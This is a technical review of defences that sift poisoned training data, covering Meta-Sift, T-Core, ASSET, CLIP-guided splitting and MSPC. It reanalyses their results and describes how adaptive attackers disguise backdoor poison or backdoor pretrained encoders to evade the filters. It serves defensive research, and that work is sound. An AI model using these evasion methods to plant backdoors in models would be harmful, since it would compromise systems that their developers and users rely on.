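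Zeng and colleagues tested part of this idea by adding Neural Cleanse's reconstructed triggers to clean images and measuring the loss for the attacker's class. A lower loss means that the reconstruction works more like the real trigger. Over five runs, the loss averaged 0.2774 with sifted base sets and 0.3321 with random clean ones. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 76% and 72% for the attacker's class, so the improvement is small, and they don't report how much it varied between runs. The result supports the claim that sifted images lead to better triggers, but showing that the images' stability is the cause would require a comparison with clean images of known and varying stability. Zeng and colleagues also looked at the selected images and found it hard to draw conclusions from them.

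The tests do not measure the most likely drawback of a base set of typical images, which is worse performance on unusual ones. The measure for the frequency detector counts only the poison caught, not false alarms on unusual clean images. Zeng and colleagues report the ASR after repair with Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, but not the accuracy on clean images. Further training on typical signs might make a model worse at recognising faded or badly lit ones. Anyone using a sifted set should therefore also measure false alarms and clean accuracy.

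### Less poison and more poison

Attacks can succeed at lower poison ratios than those in the main tests, and a few poisoned images are harder to find than many. Zeng and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 tests at lower ratios, in most cases about half and a quarter of the originals. The NCR stayed at 0% for all twelve attacks.

At the lowest poison ratios, some of these results are weak evidence on their own. For Narcissus, Poison Frogs and the label-consistent attack, only 1% of the dog images were poisoned, or 50 out of 5,000. A random selection of 100 dog images would be completely clean a little over a third of the time, and three random selections in a row would be clean about 5% of the time. The results for all three attacks together are more convincing, since nine random selections would all be clean only about once in 9,000 attempts.

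At a poison ratio of 40%, Meta-Sift again selected no poison under any of the twelve attacks. This result is not due to chance, and it supports the assumption that Meta-Sift needs only a clean majority. The NCR figures for the older filters in this test contain an error, because four of them lie between 311% and 443%, while a selection made up entirely of poison would score only 250% at this ratio. The error doesn't affect Meta-Sift's result, since an NCR of 0% means no poison however it is normalised.

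With half the data poisoned, Meta-Sift failed against every attack. The NCR ranged from 23.6% for random label flipping to 63.1% for IAB. If Zeng and colleagues normalised these figures correctly, between 12% and 32% of the images selected from the attacked classes were poisoned. Under Narcissus, about 29 of 100 selected dog images would have been poisoned, more than three times as many poisoned images as I-BAU could handle on traffic signs.

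The Meta-Sift paper presents this as a test of poisoning the majority, and says the method failed as expected because its assumption was broken. But the poison ratio was exactly 50%, so neither side had a majority, and the paper reports no test at a higher ratio. By the cross-split argument alone, the clean and poisoned halves should be interchangeable, as in the example with four clean and four flipped points, yet the selections were much cleaner than chance. Something other than a clean majority must have helped Meta-Sift. Perhaps clean images are easier to learn, or distorting an image disturbs a trigger more than the pictured object.

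The failure under random label flipping is harder to explain. When half of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, half of the dog pictures still have the label "dog", and each of the other nine labels gets only about 5.6% of them. The correct label is nine times as common as any single wrong one, so a network should learn it easily. Yet about 12% of the selected images had false labels, compared with none when 40% of the labels were wrong. A possible reason is that so many contradictory labels slow down training, and a sifter gets only two passes through the data. If so, more warm-up might improve the result, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test this.

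### Attackers who know the method

An attacker who knows about Meta-Sift might try to disguise poisoned images as clean ones. Zeng and colleagues simulated two such attackers on CIFAR-10, both with full knowledge of the method and access to the whole dataset. One used the noise described earlier, which gives poisoned images a low loss on a clean network. The other trained its own sifters and tried to make them give poisoned images high weights. The table gives the ASR of the original attacks and of the disguised versions.

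| Attack | Original | Low loss on a clean network | High weights from old sifters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flipping | 27.56% | 6.35% | 45.71% |
| Narcissus | 100% | 5.78% | 9.81% |
| BadNets | 95.78% | 88.92% | 91.64% |

The NCR was 0% in all six tests, so neither attacker got a single poisoned image into the 1,000 selected.

Each disguise disabled Narcissus. The main comparison excluded failed attacks, and the same rule would leave only the two BadNets results here, because the other four have an ASR below 50%.

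The table shows that hiding poison doesn't always make it much less effective. Fitting the images to the old sifters made targeted label flipping more effective, and BadNets lost only a few percentage points under either disguise.

The test with the old sifters also shows why it matters to train new ones. Once the images were disguised, the attacker's five sifters selected only poisoned images for the target class, while five new sifters that the defender trained on the disguised data selected none. A defender should therefore never reuse sifters that an attacker may have seen. Zeng and colleagues did not test an attacker who anticipates the new sifters, and they leave open whether a practical attack on Meta-Sift exists.

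### Why low-loss poison stayed out

Meta-Sift excluded the disguised images even though their average loss on a clean network had fallen from 5.135 to 0.0015, so cross-split loss on a fully trained model can't fully explain its success. The networks inside the sifters, however, are far from fully trained, and they probably rely on coarse features such as outline and colour. A disguise fitted to a finished network may exploit fine details that these networks haven't learnt. A truck with a patch and the label "dog" would then still look like a truck to them, and its loss would still be high. The random distortions could have a similar effect, because blurring or cropping an image can damage a finely tuned disguise.

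Early-loss scanning is a filter that keeps the images with the highest loss after five passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, Narcissus images made up 18% of the dogs it selected, although only 10% of all dogs were poisoned. They were overrepresented even though the Narcissus pattern is meant to lower the loss, which fits the idea that a network early in training doesn't yet respond to the pattern as a fully trained one does. On GTSRB, however, Narcissus images made up only about 3% of the selection from the attacked class, so this explanation can't hold everywhere.

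The BadNets result on GTSRB points more towards the distortions. The same filter selected few triggered signs there, which suggests that most of them had a low loss after five passes. Meta-Sift still separated them from the clean signs almost perfectly. It stops earlier than the filter, but it also computes its weights from distorted copies, in which the patch may be blurred or partly missing.

Two more measurements would help decide between these explanations. One is the loss of the disguised images on the sifters' own networks, before and after distortion. The other is the NCR of the same test without distortion. Zeng and colleagues report neither, and give three general reasons for their method's robustness.

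Meta-Sift's argument that every attack shifts poisoned data away from a clean majority mostly restates the method's assumption. It needs an explanation of why the disguised images still have a different loss in the sifters even though the difference had disappeared on the clean network.

The small size of the selection, which they also mention, must be part of the answer, but it would not keep the poison out by itself. Disguised BadNets images made up a third of the dog class. If their weights had been distributed like those of the clean dog images, about 33 of every 100 selected dog images would have been poisoned. Meta-Sift selected none in three runs, so its weights still separated poisoned images from clean ones, at least at the top of the ranking. The disguised images may have received weights as high as those of ordinary clean dog images, but not as high as those of the easiest 2%.

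The remaining reason is that Meta-Sift is a bilevel optimisation, which makes the best possible attack against it difficult to compute. But an attacker only needs an attack that gets a few images into the base set. Sleeper Agent already uses approximate solutions to a bilevel problem, as does Meta-Sift itself. The difficulty may explain why these two attackers failed, but one with a better approximation might still succeed.

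## Sifting with a pretrained model

Meta-Sift trains its classifiers from scratch on the suspect data. Many developers instead use transfer learning, in which they train only a small classifier on top of an encoder, a network that someone else has already trained to turn images into lists of features. This saves computation, but it also gives a sifter less to measure, because training on the suspect data leaves most of the network unchanged.

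Sifting can use a pretrained model in two ways. T-Core, from April 2025, sifts data using the features of a pretrained encoder that may itself contain a backdoor. A method from July 2025 uses CLIP, trained on images and text from the internet, to check the labels of a dataset that CLIP wasn't trained on.

### Three places for a backdoor

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues present T-Core, short for "Trusted Core", in *Secure Transfer Learning*. Their defender has downloaded an encoder, collected a labelled dataset and owns a device that can train only a few layers. None of the data is known to be clean. The attacker may have poisoned:

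- the encoder, so that it gives triggered images the features of the attacker's target class
- the dataset, while the encoder is clean
- both, with the same trigger.

The defender doesn't know which of these has happened, if any.

A backdoored encoder is dangerous even if the dataset is clean. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on top of an encoder backdoored by an attack called DRUPE, using clean images from SVHN, a collection of house-number digits. The classifier still assigned 92.71% of digits containing the trigger to the attacker's class.

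### Neighbours that stay the same

T-Core first trains a classification head of three linear layers on the whole suspect dataset, leaving the encoder unchanged. It then records each image's representation at the output of the encoder and at the outputs of the head's first two layers. Topological Invariance Sifting (TIS) looks for images whose surroundings stay the same in all three sets of representations. It applies two rules to each class in turn.

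The majority rule removes small groups. At each point, a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups images of the class that lie close together, without needing the number of groups in advance. TIS keeps only the images that belong to the largest group at all three points.

The consistency rule ranks the images that remain. For each image *x* of class *k*, TIS finds the 50 nearest images in the whole dataset at each point *l*, which form the set $N^l(x)$. Its score is the number of neighbours that appear at every point and have the same label:

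$$c(x) = \left| N^1(x) \cap N^2(x) \cap N^3(x) \cap D_k \right|$$

The images with the highest scores, up to 1% of the class, become the seed set.

A typical speed-limit sign should score well, because the encoder already places it among other speed-limit signs and the head can fit its label without moving it. A stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" starts out among stop signs, which the score doesn't count because their label is different. To fit its label, the head has to move it towards the speed-limit signs, so its neighbours change as it moves.

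Stickered signs could still pass the consistency rule. If the encoder reacts strongly to the sticker, they form a tight group at every point, and because they all have the same label, they count as each other's consistent neighbours. So T-Core needs the majority rule, which removes such a group if it is separate from the clean signs and has fewer images. Like Meta-Sift, TIS therefore assumes that most images in each class are clean, but it doesn't use the loss.

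Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method. This attacker runs TIS on clean data and computes a single pattern that moves images towards the seed images of the target class at every layer. On CIFAR-10, the seed set contained 0, 1 and 4 poisoned images when the pattern could change each pixel by at most 4, 8 and 12 steps out of 255, respectively. At 16 steps it contained 38, and the attack success rate after the full defence was 92.52%. They regard 16 as a large change, but the Narcissus attack usually allows the same amount. Narcissus is not among the seven attacks on the dataset that they tested.

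### Meta-Sift on top of an encoder

Zhang and colleagues compared TIS with Meta-Sift on five datasets, with poison making up 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the target class. They tested nine attacks on each dataset. Seven poisoned only the dataset, and two also used an encoder backdoored with the same trigger. The two encoder attacks used on the ImageNet subset were different from those used on the other datasets. TIS selected no poison in 212 of the 225 cases, and most of its errors were on SVHN.

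The table shows some of Meta-Sift's results. SIG is a clean-label attack that adds faint stripes to images of the target class, and WaNet warps images slightly and gives them false labels.

| Dataset and attack | Images selected from the target class | Poisoned at 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 55–71 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 68 |
| CIFAR-10, SIG | 50 | 5 | 19 | 34 | 29 | 48 |
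| GTSRB, BadNets | 25–32 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GTSRB, Blended | 25–32 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 25–32 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| SVHN, BadNets | about 117–151 | 1 | 1 | 27 | almost all | almost all |
| SVHN, WaNet | about 117–151 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SVHN, DRUPE encoder | about 154–198 | 3 | 123 | 12 | 173 | 197 |

These results are much worse than the perfect scores in Meta-Sift's own tests, which included the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 with a third of the target class poisoned. In several cases the selection was much worse than a random one. For example, with SIG at 20%, 34 of the 50 selected images were poisoned, an NCR of 340%. But on the ImageNet subset, Meta-Sift selected no BadNets poison at any ratio. It also did better than TIS against WaNet on SVHN, where TIS selected 0 to 3 poisoned digits at each ratio.

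The results also vary in ways that the poison ratio can't explain. With the DRUPE encoder, Meta-Sift selected 123 poisoned digits at 15% poison but only 12 at 20%. With Blended on CIFAR-10, none of the images it selected were poisoned at 25%, but nearly all were at 30%. The comparison gives only one count per case, so another random seed could have changed some of these numbers a lot. Still, a selection made up almost entirely of poison shows that the ranking separated at least some of the poison from the clean images but put it at the wrong end.

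This could happen if Meta-Sift mostly selects images that a briefly trained classifier fits well. A head on top of a fixed encoder learns quickly, and a trigger that stands out in the encoder's features may give some poisoned images the lowest losses of all. In Zhang and colleagues' training curves, the head learnt clean images faster than Blended ones on average, but a 1% selection depends on the lowest individual losses.

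### What the failure says about the signal

Zhang and colleagues adapted the official Meta-Sift code to train a head on top of a pretrained encoder. They set it to select 1% of the data, but they don't describe any of the tuning that Meta-Sift needs for a new dataset. A head that learns faster would probably need a shorter warm-up. Zhang and colleagues had no part in Meta-Sift, but they did design a competing method.

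If the dataset is poisoned but the pretrained model is not, a head trained only on clean signs should still have a high loss on images with false labels. Meta-Sift's shortcuts could fail even when this difference in loss is present. One could test for the difference directly by training the head on images known to be clean, then comparing its loss on poisoned images with its loss on other clean images. Zhang and colleagues don't report this test.

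A high loss is probably weaker evidence of poison on SVHN, because many clean digits have a high loss too. The encoders were trained on ordinary photographs, and without a defence, classifiers built on the backdoored encoders reached only about 58% to 73% accuracy on clean digits. Zhang and colleagues also point out that many SVHN images show parts of neighbouring digits.

If the encoder and the dataset share a trigger, cross-split loss no longer separates poisoned examples from clean ones. With the DRUPE encoder, a head trained only on clean digits still gives most triggered digits the label that the poisoned examples carry, so most poisoned examples would have a low loss even if the training split were clean. A better solver or more careful tuning wouldn't fix this, so a defender who can't trust the encoder shouldn't rely on cross-split loss.

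TIS was also faster, taking 294 seconds on all of CIFAR-10 compared with 489 for Meta-Sift. These results give a defender who trains only a head a good reason not to use Meta-Sift as published. They are much weaker evidence about training from scratch, where the sifter can change every layer.

### Growing the seed set with reversed losses

A seed set of 1% is too small for most purposes, so T-Core enlarges it. It adapts confusion training, a method for detecting poison, which trains a network on the suspect data while giving it wrong labels for some clean images. T-Core uses the seeds as the clean images and minimises

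$$\lambda \, L(h(X), Y) + (1-\lambda) \, L(h(X'), Y^*)$$

Here *h* is the network, *X* is a batch of the remaining data with its given labels *Y*, and *X′* is a batch of seeds with randomly chosen wrong labels *Y\**. The weight λ balances the two batches. T-Core then moves the 5% of the remaining images with the highest loss into the clean set and repeats the procedure with a newly initialised head.

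Choosing the images with the highest loss works because the wrong labels make the network forget what an ordinary speed-limit sign looks like, which also raises the loss of clean signs outside the seed set. The seeds contain no stickers, so the network can still learn that a sticker means "speed limit". If the network spreads its predictions for clean signs evenly over the 43 classes of GTSRB, their loss is ln 43, or about 3.8, while a stickered sign that gets a probability of 0.9 for its label has a loss of about 0.1.

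T-Core uses cross-split loss in reverse. Meta-Sift looks for a model that has learnt the clean images, so a high loss indicates poison, whereas T-Core makes a model unlearn the clean images, so a high loss indicates that an image is clean. In both methods, learning or unlearning one part of the data affects the loss on similar images in the other part. T-Core separates the two parts less strictly, though, because it also trains the network on the images whose loss it measures.

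Zhang and colleagues test only attacks that use triggers, so their results can't show one drawback of the reversal. A cat labeled "dog" with no trigger would probably have a high loss after confusion training, just like a clean image, so T-Core might add it to the clean set, as early-loss scanning did with false labels.

In trigger attacks, the enlarged set contains very few poisoned images at first. The table shows how many it contained when 20% of the target class was poisoned.

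| Share of the dataset selected | CIFAR-10, WaNet | SVHN, WaNet | STL-10, BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 5,000 | 5 of 7,325 | 0 of 500 |
| 20% | 0 of 10,000 | 22 of 14,651 | 0 of 1,000 |
| 30% | 115 of 15,000 | 67 of 21,977 | 0 of 1,500 |
| 50% | 387 of 25,000 | 245 of 36,628 | 82 of 2,500 |

At 10%, no selection from CIFAR-10 contained more than two poisoned images under any of the seven attacks, while a random selection would contain about 125. The method also tolerated some errors in the seeds. Under SIG on SVHN, six seeds were poisoned, but the expansion to 7,325 images added only one more poisoned image.

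When Zhang and colleagues select half the dataset, their own counts show that the share of poison can exceed 1%, although they write that it stays below that. It is 1.5% on CIFAR-10 with WaNet and 3.3% with BadNets on STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled images. The STL-10 selection contains 82 of the 125 poisoned images, more than the 62 or so expected from a random half, so the ranking is reliable at the top but not in the middle.

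In the same experiments, clean images were much easier to find than poisoned ones. Zhang and colleagues also ran confusion training as a detector in this setting, starting with 1,000 clean images. It detected none of the BadNets or Blended poison, because the images with the lowest loss included many clean ones. The images with the highest loss were nearly all clean.

T-Core also uses its clean set to repair the encoder. It damages the encoder's normalisation layers, then checks which channels (groups of weights that each detect one pattern) help most to restore accuracy on the clean images. It resets the 10% that help least and retrains them together with the head, gradually adding more data. Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates below 10% in all three settings. However, accuracy can drop sharply on a small dataset. With one backdoored encoder, it fell from 76.58% to 55.23% on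 STL-10.

A clean set alone did not make every defence work. When Zhang and colleagues gave I-BAU 30% of GTSRB as clean data but let it change only the model's head, accuracy fell from about 80% to between 13% and 18%. T-Core's final training stage, with the same clean data and restriction, kept accuracy at about 80%.

### ASSET and its opposed losses

T-Core was not the first method to push the losses on two sets of data in opposite directions. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, started from a small clean base set *C*, which needs no labels, and a suspect dataset *D*. In its simplest form, their method trains a network by solving

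$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x \in C} L(\theta, x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} L(\theta, x)$$

The left-hand term lowers the loss on the base set, and the right-hand term raises it on the suspect data. Clean images in the suspect data resemble the base set, so the two effects roughly cancel. Nothing in the base set resembles a stickered stop sign with the label "speed limit", so the loss on that image only goes up. A high loss then indicates poison, as in Meta-Sift, but ASSET creates the difference in loss deliberately instead of relying on one that arises in ordinary training.

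The simple form fails when poison is rare, because the term that raises the loss on suspect data then acts almost entirely on clean images. It also fails when poison takes a long time to learn, because a large network eventually learns to give everything in the suspect data a high loss. ASSET therefore adds an inner step in which a small network picks the most suspicious images in each batch, and the main network is trained to raise the loss only on those.

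Pan and colleagues support the idea with a result from statistics. If *P* is the distribution of clean images and *Q* that of poisoned ones, the best possible detector has an error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \lVert P - Q \rVert_{TV}\right)$$

where the total variation distance $\lVert P - Q \rVert_{TV}$ is 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. The error is then zero, so a perfect detector exists. This doesn't show that training will find it, and natural cats in hats would make the distributions overlap.

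In their tests on CIFAR-10 with training from scratch, ASSET caught an average of 95.8% of poisoned images over seven attacks. It caught 92% of the Narcissus images, while none of the seven other detectors caught more than 12%. With transfer learning, it caught an average of 97.2% over four attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' test, ASSET caught only 32.16% of BadNets poison and 22.88% of Blended poison, although it again had 1,000 clean images.

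The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differed. ASSET's detector is a complete network, even if only the last layer of the final classifier is trained. Zhang and colleagues assume a device that can't train a complete network, and they suggest that a head alone has too little freedom to separate poisoned images from clean ones. They also poisoned only 20% of one class, which is 2.5% of CIFAR-10, whereas Pan and colleagues poisoned 20% of the whole dataset for BadNets and Blended. The encoders differed too. ASSET may therefore work well for a defender with enough computing power, but it needs a base set first. Pan and colleagues mention Meta-Sift as one way to get it.

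### Checking labels with CLIP

Another way to keep poison out of the training split is to use a model that has never trained on the suspect data. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use CLIP for this. (They are not the team that developed FaMUS.) CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing each image with the names of the classes. For an image *x* with the given label *y*, the method computes

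$$S^{\text{CLIP}}(x, y) = -\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y \mid x)$$

Xu and colleagues call this an entropy score but point out that it is the loss on the given label. Entropy in the usual sense would measure how uncertain CLIP's prediction is, regardless of the label. The score is a cross-split loss with outside data in place of the training split. A stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" gets a high score because CLIP classifies it as a stop sign.

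Clean-label poison can pass this check, so the method also computes the same loss with a model trained on the suspect data for five passes. It treats unusually low losses as suspicious because models tend to learn triggers quickly. It then ranks all images by each loss and discards those in the top 20% for CLIP or the bottom 20% for the suspect model, which leaves about 70% of the data.

The suspect model's rule uses the same idea as early-loss scanning. That filter's main weakness was false labels, and CLIP's rule removes many of them.

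Neither rule looks well suited to Narcissus. CLIP would probably have a low loss on its images, and the results of early-loss scanning on CIFAR-10 suggest that many of them would pass the other rule too. Xu and colleagues tested three other clean-label attacks, but not Narcissus.

The fixed percentages also limit how much poison the split can remove. If 40% of all labels are wrong, CLIP's rule can discard at most half of the mislabelled images, and the other rule won't catch many of the rest because false labels tend to have high early losses. A defender could set stricter thresholds but would then discard more clean data.

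### Defences that use the CLIP split

Xu and colleagues used the split to supply data to defences that normally need a clean base set, and compared this with giving each defence 5% of the training data, all known to be clean. The table shows the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10. The fixed-trigger attacks are BadNets and Blended, and the four variable-trigger attacks change the trigger from image to image. Fine-Pruning and ANP remove suspicious neurons, and MCR searches for a clean model between two trained ones.

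| Defence | Fixed trigger, 5% clean data | Fixed trigger, CLIP split | Variable trigger, 5% clean data | Variable trigger, CLIP split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 21.7% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 25.2% |
| MCR | 51.1% | 1.4% | 47.9% | 24.3% |
| I-BAU | 16.5% | 25.7% | 30.3% | 6.2% |
| ANP | 21.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

The split gave better results than clean data in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was I-BAU against fixed triggers, perhaps because I-BAU is very sensitive to leftover poison.

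The split contains about 14 times as many images as the clean base set, so the comparison doesn't show that the split is pure. Xu and colleagues think the extra images explain the improvement. Separating the effect of purity from that of size would require giving the defences a clean set as large as the split, or drawing only 5% of the data from the split. These success rates also don't measure how many poisoned images the split let through.

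After the split, Xu and colleagues' full defence trains the suspect model again on the clean part, makes it unlearn the labels of the most suspicious images, and moves its predictions on those images closer to CLIP's. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate of eleven attacks from 97.2% to 0.2% and slightly raised accuracy. It took less than three minutes once the suspect model had been trained.

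### When the outside model is weak or poisoned

The method requires CLIP to have some ability to classify the task's images. On SVHN it classified only 13.4% of images correctly, little better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The BPP attack, which gives images false labels, still succeeded every time after the defence. Two other attacks on SVHN failed, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the suspect model's low losses on the poisoned images.

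They also made CLIP less accurate by adding noise to its outputs. The defence still kept attack success rates at or below 5% when CLIP's accuracy was 11.6% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. These accuracies seem lower than the one for SVHN, but the datasets have 100 and 200 classes, so CLIP was still right about 12 times as often as a random guess on CIFAR-100 and 15 times as often on Tiny-ImageNet.

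A defender who uses CLIP also has to trust whoever collected its training data. Xu and colleagues used a version trained on two billion image-text pairs from the web. They also tested versions with a BadNets backdoor, including one with the same trigger and target class as the poisoned dataset, and the attack's success rate stayed at 0.6% or lower. But the suspect model's rule easily catches BadNets, so the test doesn't show what would happen if CLIP were backdoored and the dataset contained a trigger that the rule misses.

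The paper's guarantee for an idealised version of the split applies only if both scoring models are independent of the images they score. CLIP may come close to meeting this condition, but the suspect model doesn't, because it was trained on the same images. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover the method they use.

### Why the papers are hard to compare

Readers can't rank the three methods by comparing their reported results, because the papers often test attacks with the same name under very different conditions and use different measures. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues normally poisoned 2.5% of the data, Xu and colleagues 5%, and Pan and colleagues 20% in their transfer-learning test. Zhang and colleagues count the poison in a selection, Pan and colleagues report how much poison a detector catches, and Xu and colleagues report how often the attack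 succeeds afterwards.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found the same problem across the field when they reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% were tested on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Few papers considered clean-label attacks, and hardly any tested an attacker who knows the defence or reported running time and memory use. The papers on Meta-Sift, T-Core and CLIP-guided splitting are better than most by these standards, since all three include clean-label attacks, informed attackers and running times.

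Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, five attacks, three datasets and four network architectures. The defences' performance depended heavily on the setup, and good results on easy datasets often did not carry over to harder ones. Meta-Sift's results on CIFAR-10 with and without a pretrained encoder fit this pattern.

Abad and colleagues' review is less useful for choosing a sifter. Fewer than 5% of the defences it covers work on the data before training, and nearly 60% deal with a finished model. They also assume throughout, as most of the literature does, that the defender already has a trusted clean dataset.

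## Other bilevel selectors, for images and for language models

Meta-Sift learns a weight for every training example and evaluates the weights by cross-split loss. Other selectors also learn weights by bilevel optimisation but evaluate them differently. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, look for images whose predicted class stays the same as the pixels get brighter, and try to find all the poison rather than just a small clean subset. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, select training data for language models, guided by a trusted set of safe examples.

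### Predictions that survive brightening

A network trained on stickered stop signs links the sticker very strongly to "speed limit". If a program triples all pixel values, an ordinary sign looks overexposed and the network may change its prediction, but a stickered sign often keeps the attacker's class. An earlier detector, SCALE-UP, measures this with scaled prediction consistency (SPC):

$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{n \in S} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat y(x) = \hat y(n \cdot x)\right]$$

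Here $\hat y(x)$ is the class that the trained network predicts for image *x*, and *S* contains the scaling factors 2 to 12. The bracket equals 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise, so an image that keeps its class at 9 of the 11 factors scores 0.82. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the program sets anything above 1 to 1.

SPC needs a network that has already learnt the backdoor, whereas cross-split loss needs one that hasn't. SPC also doesn't use the label in the dataset, so it has no obvious way to find examples whose labels were flipped without adding a trigger.

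Pal and colleagues found that plain SPC works better against some attacks than others. On CIFAR-10, its AUC for telling poisoned images from clean ones was 0.83 for BadNets but only 0.50 for the Blended attack, which is no better than chance. One reason is that scaled pixel values are capped at 1. A grey trigger pixel of 0.3 turns white at a factor of 4, and a white patch disappears once the background around it turns white. In one of their examples, the Blended pattern had almost vanished at a factor of 7.

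Clean images can also score high. A dark object keeps its shape at large brightening factors because its pixels take longer to reach white. In another image, brightening erased most of a cat but left a yellow patch, and the network still predicted "cat". It also predicted "cat" when Pal and colleagues pasted the patch onto a black image.

### A mask that isolates the trigger

Their repair, mask-aware SPC (MSPC), darkens the image slightly and covers everything except the trigger before scaling:

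$$\ell(x, m) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{n \in S} \phi_n, \qquad x^m = (x - \tau) \odot m$$

The mask *m* has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel. The term $\phi_n$ is 1 if the network predicts the same class for *x* and $n \cdot x^m$, and −1 otherwise. Where the mask is 0, the image stays black for every factor *n*, so a white patch remains visible and a clean image loses its dark object. The shift τ of 0.1 lowers a trigger pixel from 0.3 to 0.2, which a factor of 4 raises only to 0.8.

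With 11 factors, ℓ cannot be zero. It is positive if the prediction stays the same at six or more of them, and Pal and colleagues then classify the image as poisoned.

The defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so the method has to learn the mask together with the split. Let $w_i$ be 1 if the method marks image *i* as poisoned and 0 if it marks it as clean:

$$\min_{w} \; \sum_i (1 - w_i)\, \ell(x_i, m_w)$$

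$$\text{subject to} \quad m_w = \arg\min_{m} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_i w_i\, d_i(m) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The inner problem is to find a small mask that keeps predictions stable on the images marked as poisoned. The term $d_i(m)$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's class probabilities for the masked and brightened copies are from those for the original. It replaces the count of agreements, which has no useful gradient. The penalty with weight λ keeps the mask small. The outer problem is to minimise the total ℓ of the images marked as clean. For a fixed mask, the solution is to mark an image as poisoned whenever its ℓ is positive.

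The program starts with a mask that covers nothing, marks the images it judges to be poisoned, fits the mask to them, and repeats. On CIFAR-10 it does this four times. The network never changes, and the outer step treats the mask as a constant, so the method needs no hypergradient.

This can work even when the first marks are very poor. With a cut-off of 0.5, plain SPC caught 12.7% of Blended poison on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 18.3% of clean images. With 5,000 poisoned images among 50,000, only about 7% of the flagged images would be poisoned. The finished MSPC method caught 99.9% of the poison, so if its first marks were about as bad, the mask still located the trigger. This may be because all images share one mask, and the trigger is the only pattern many of them have in common.

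### Does Meta-Sift need a threshold?

Meta-Sift ranks images but doesn't set a cut-off between clean and poisoned ones. Pal and colleagues object that a defender who wants to find all the poison must therefore know the poison ratio or guess the cut-off. They also argue that Meta-Sift solves an easier problem. In a dataset with 45,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned images, picking out a tenth of the clean ones leaves much more room for error than picking out a tenth of the poisoned ones.

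In a test with BadNets on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift's selection was accurate when it contained a small fraction of the clean images, but it deteriorated when it had to include 80% to 100% of them. MSPC's selection contained no poison at any size.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't affect Meta-Sift's stated goal of finding a small clean subset. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that identifying poison accurately isn't part of that goal. A defender who needs only a base set can take the top of the ranking, but the objection matters to someone who wants to keep nearly all the clean data for training.

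MSPC's automatic threshold of zero also flags many clean images on CIFAR-10. With BadNets, it caught all 5,000 poisoned images but flagged 15.6% of the clean ones, or about 7,000, so more than half of the flagged images were clean. A fixed threshold of zero removes the need to choose one, but another value might work better.

### Detection results

Pal and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, usually with 10% poison and three runs per attack. They switched off data augmentation because it can weaken attacks. Switching it off probably also helps a detector that depends on the network learning the backdoor well. The table shows average results on CIFAR-10. STRIP, an older detector, blends each image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction changes. It used 100 clean images.

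| Attack | AUC, plain SPC | AUC, STRIP | AUC, MSPC | Poison caught by MSPC | Clean images flagged by MSPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 100% | 15.6% |
| Blended | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 99.9% | 10.4% |
| Label-consistent | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 99.6% | 14.3% |
| TUAP | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 99.0% | 15.1% |
| Trojan | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 100% | 10.2% |
| WaNet | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 87.9% | 11.3% |
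| DFST | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.58 | not reported | not reported |
| Adaptive Blend | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 90.4% | 12.0% |

TUAP adds an optimised pattern and a patch to images of the target class, and Trojan uses a trigger computed from a network's weights. DFST repaints the whole image in the style of a sunrise. Adaptive Blend poisons 0.3% of the data, puts half of its trigger into each training image it alters, and leaves half of those images with their true labels.

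MSPC beats plain SPC on every attack, but STRIP beats MSPC on six of the eight. MSPC has the higher average AUC (0.89 compared with 0.85) only because STRIP does so badly on Adaptive Blend. Without that attack, STRIP averages 0.95 and MSPC 0.89. A defender with 100 clean images, which Meta-Sift could supply, might therefore prefer STRIP.

DFST is MSPC's clearest failure. Two other detectors that need no clean data reached AUCs of 0.85 and 0.89 on it. DFST changes the style of the whole image, so there may be no small area for a mask to isolate. That can't be the full explanation, though, because WaNet's warping also affects the whole image.

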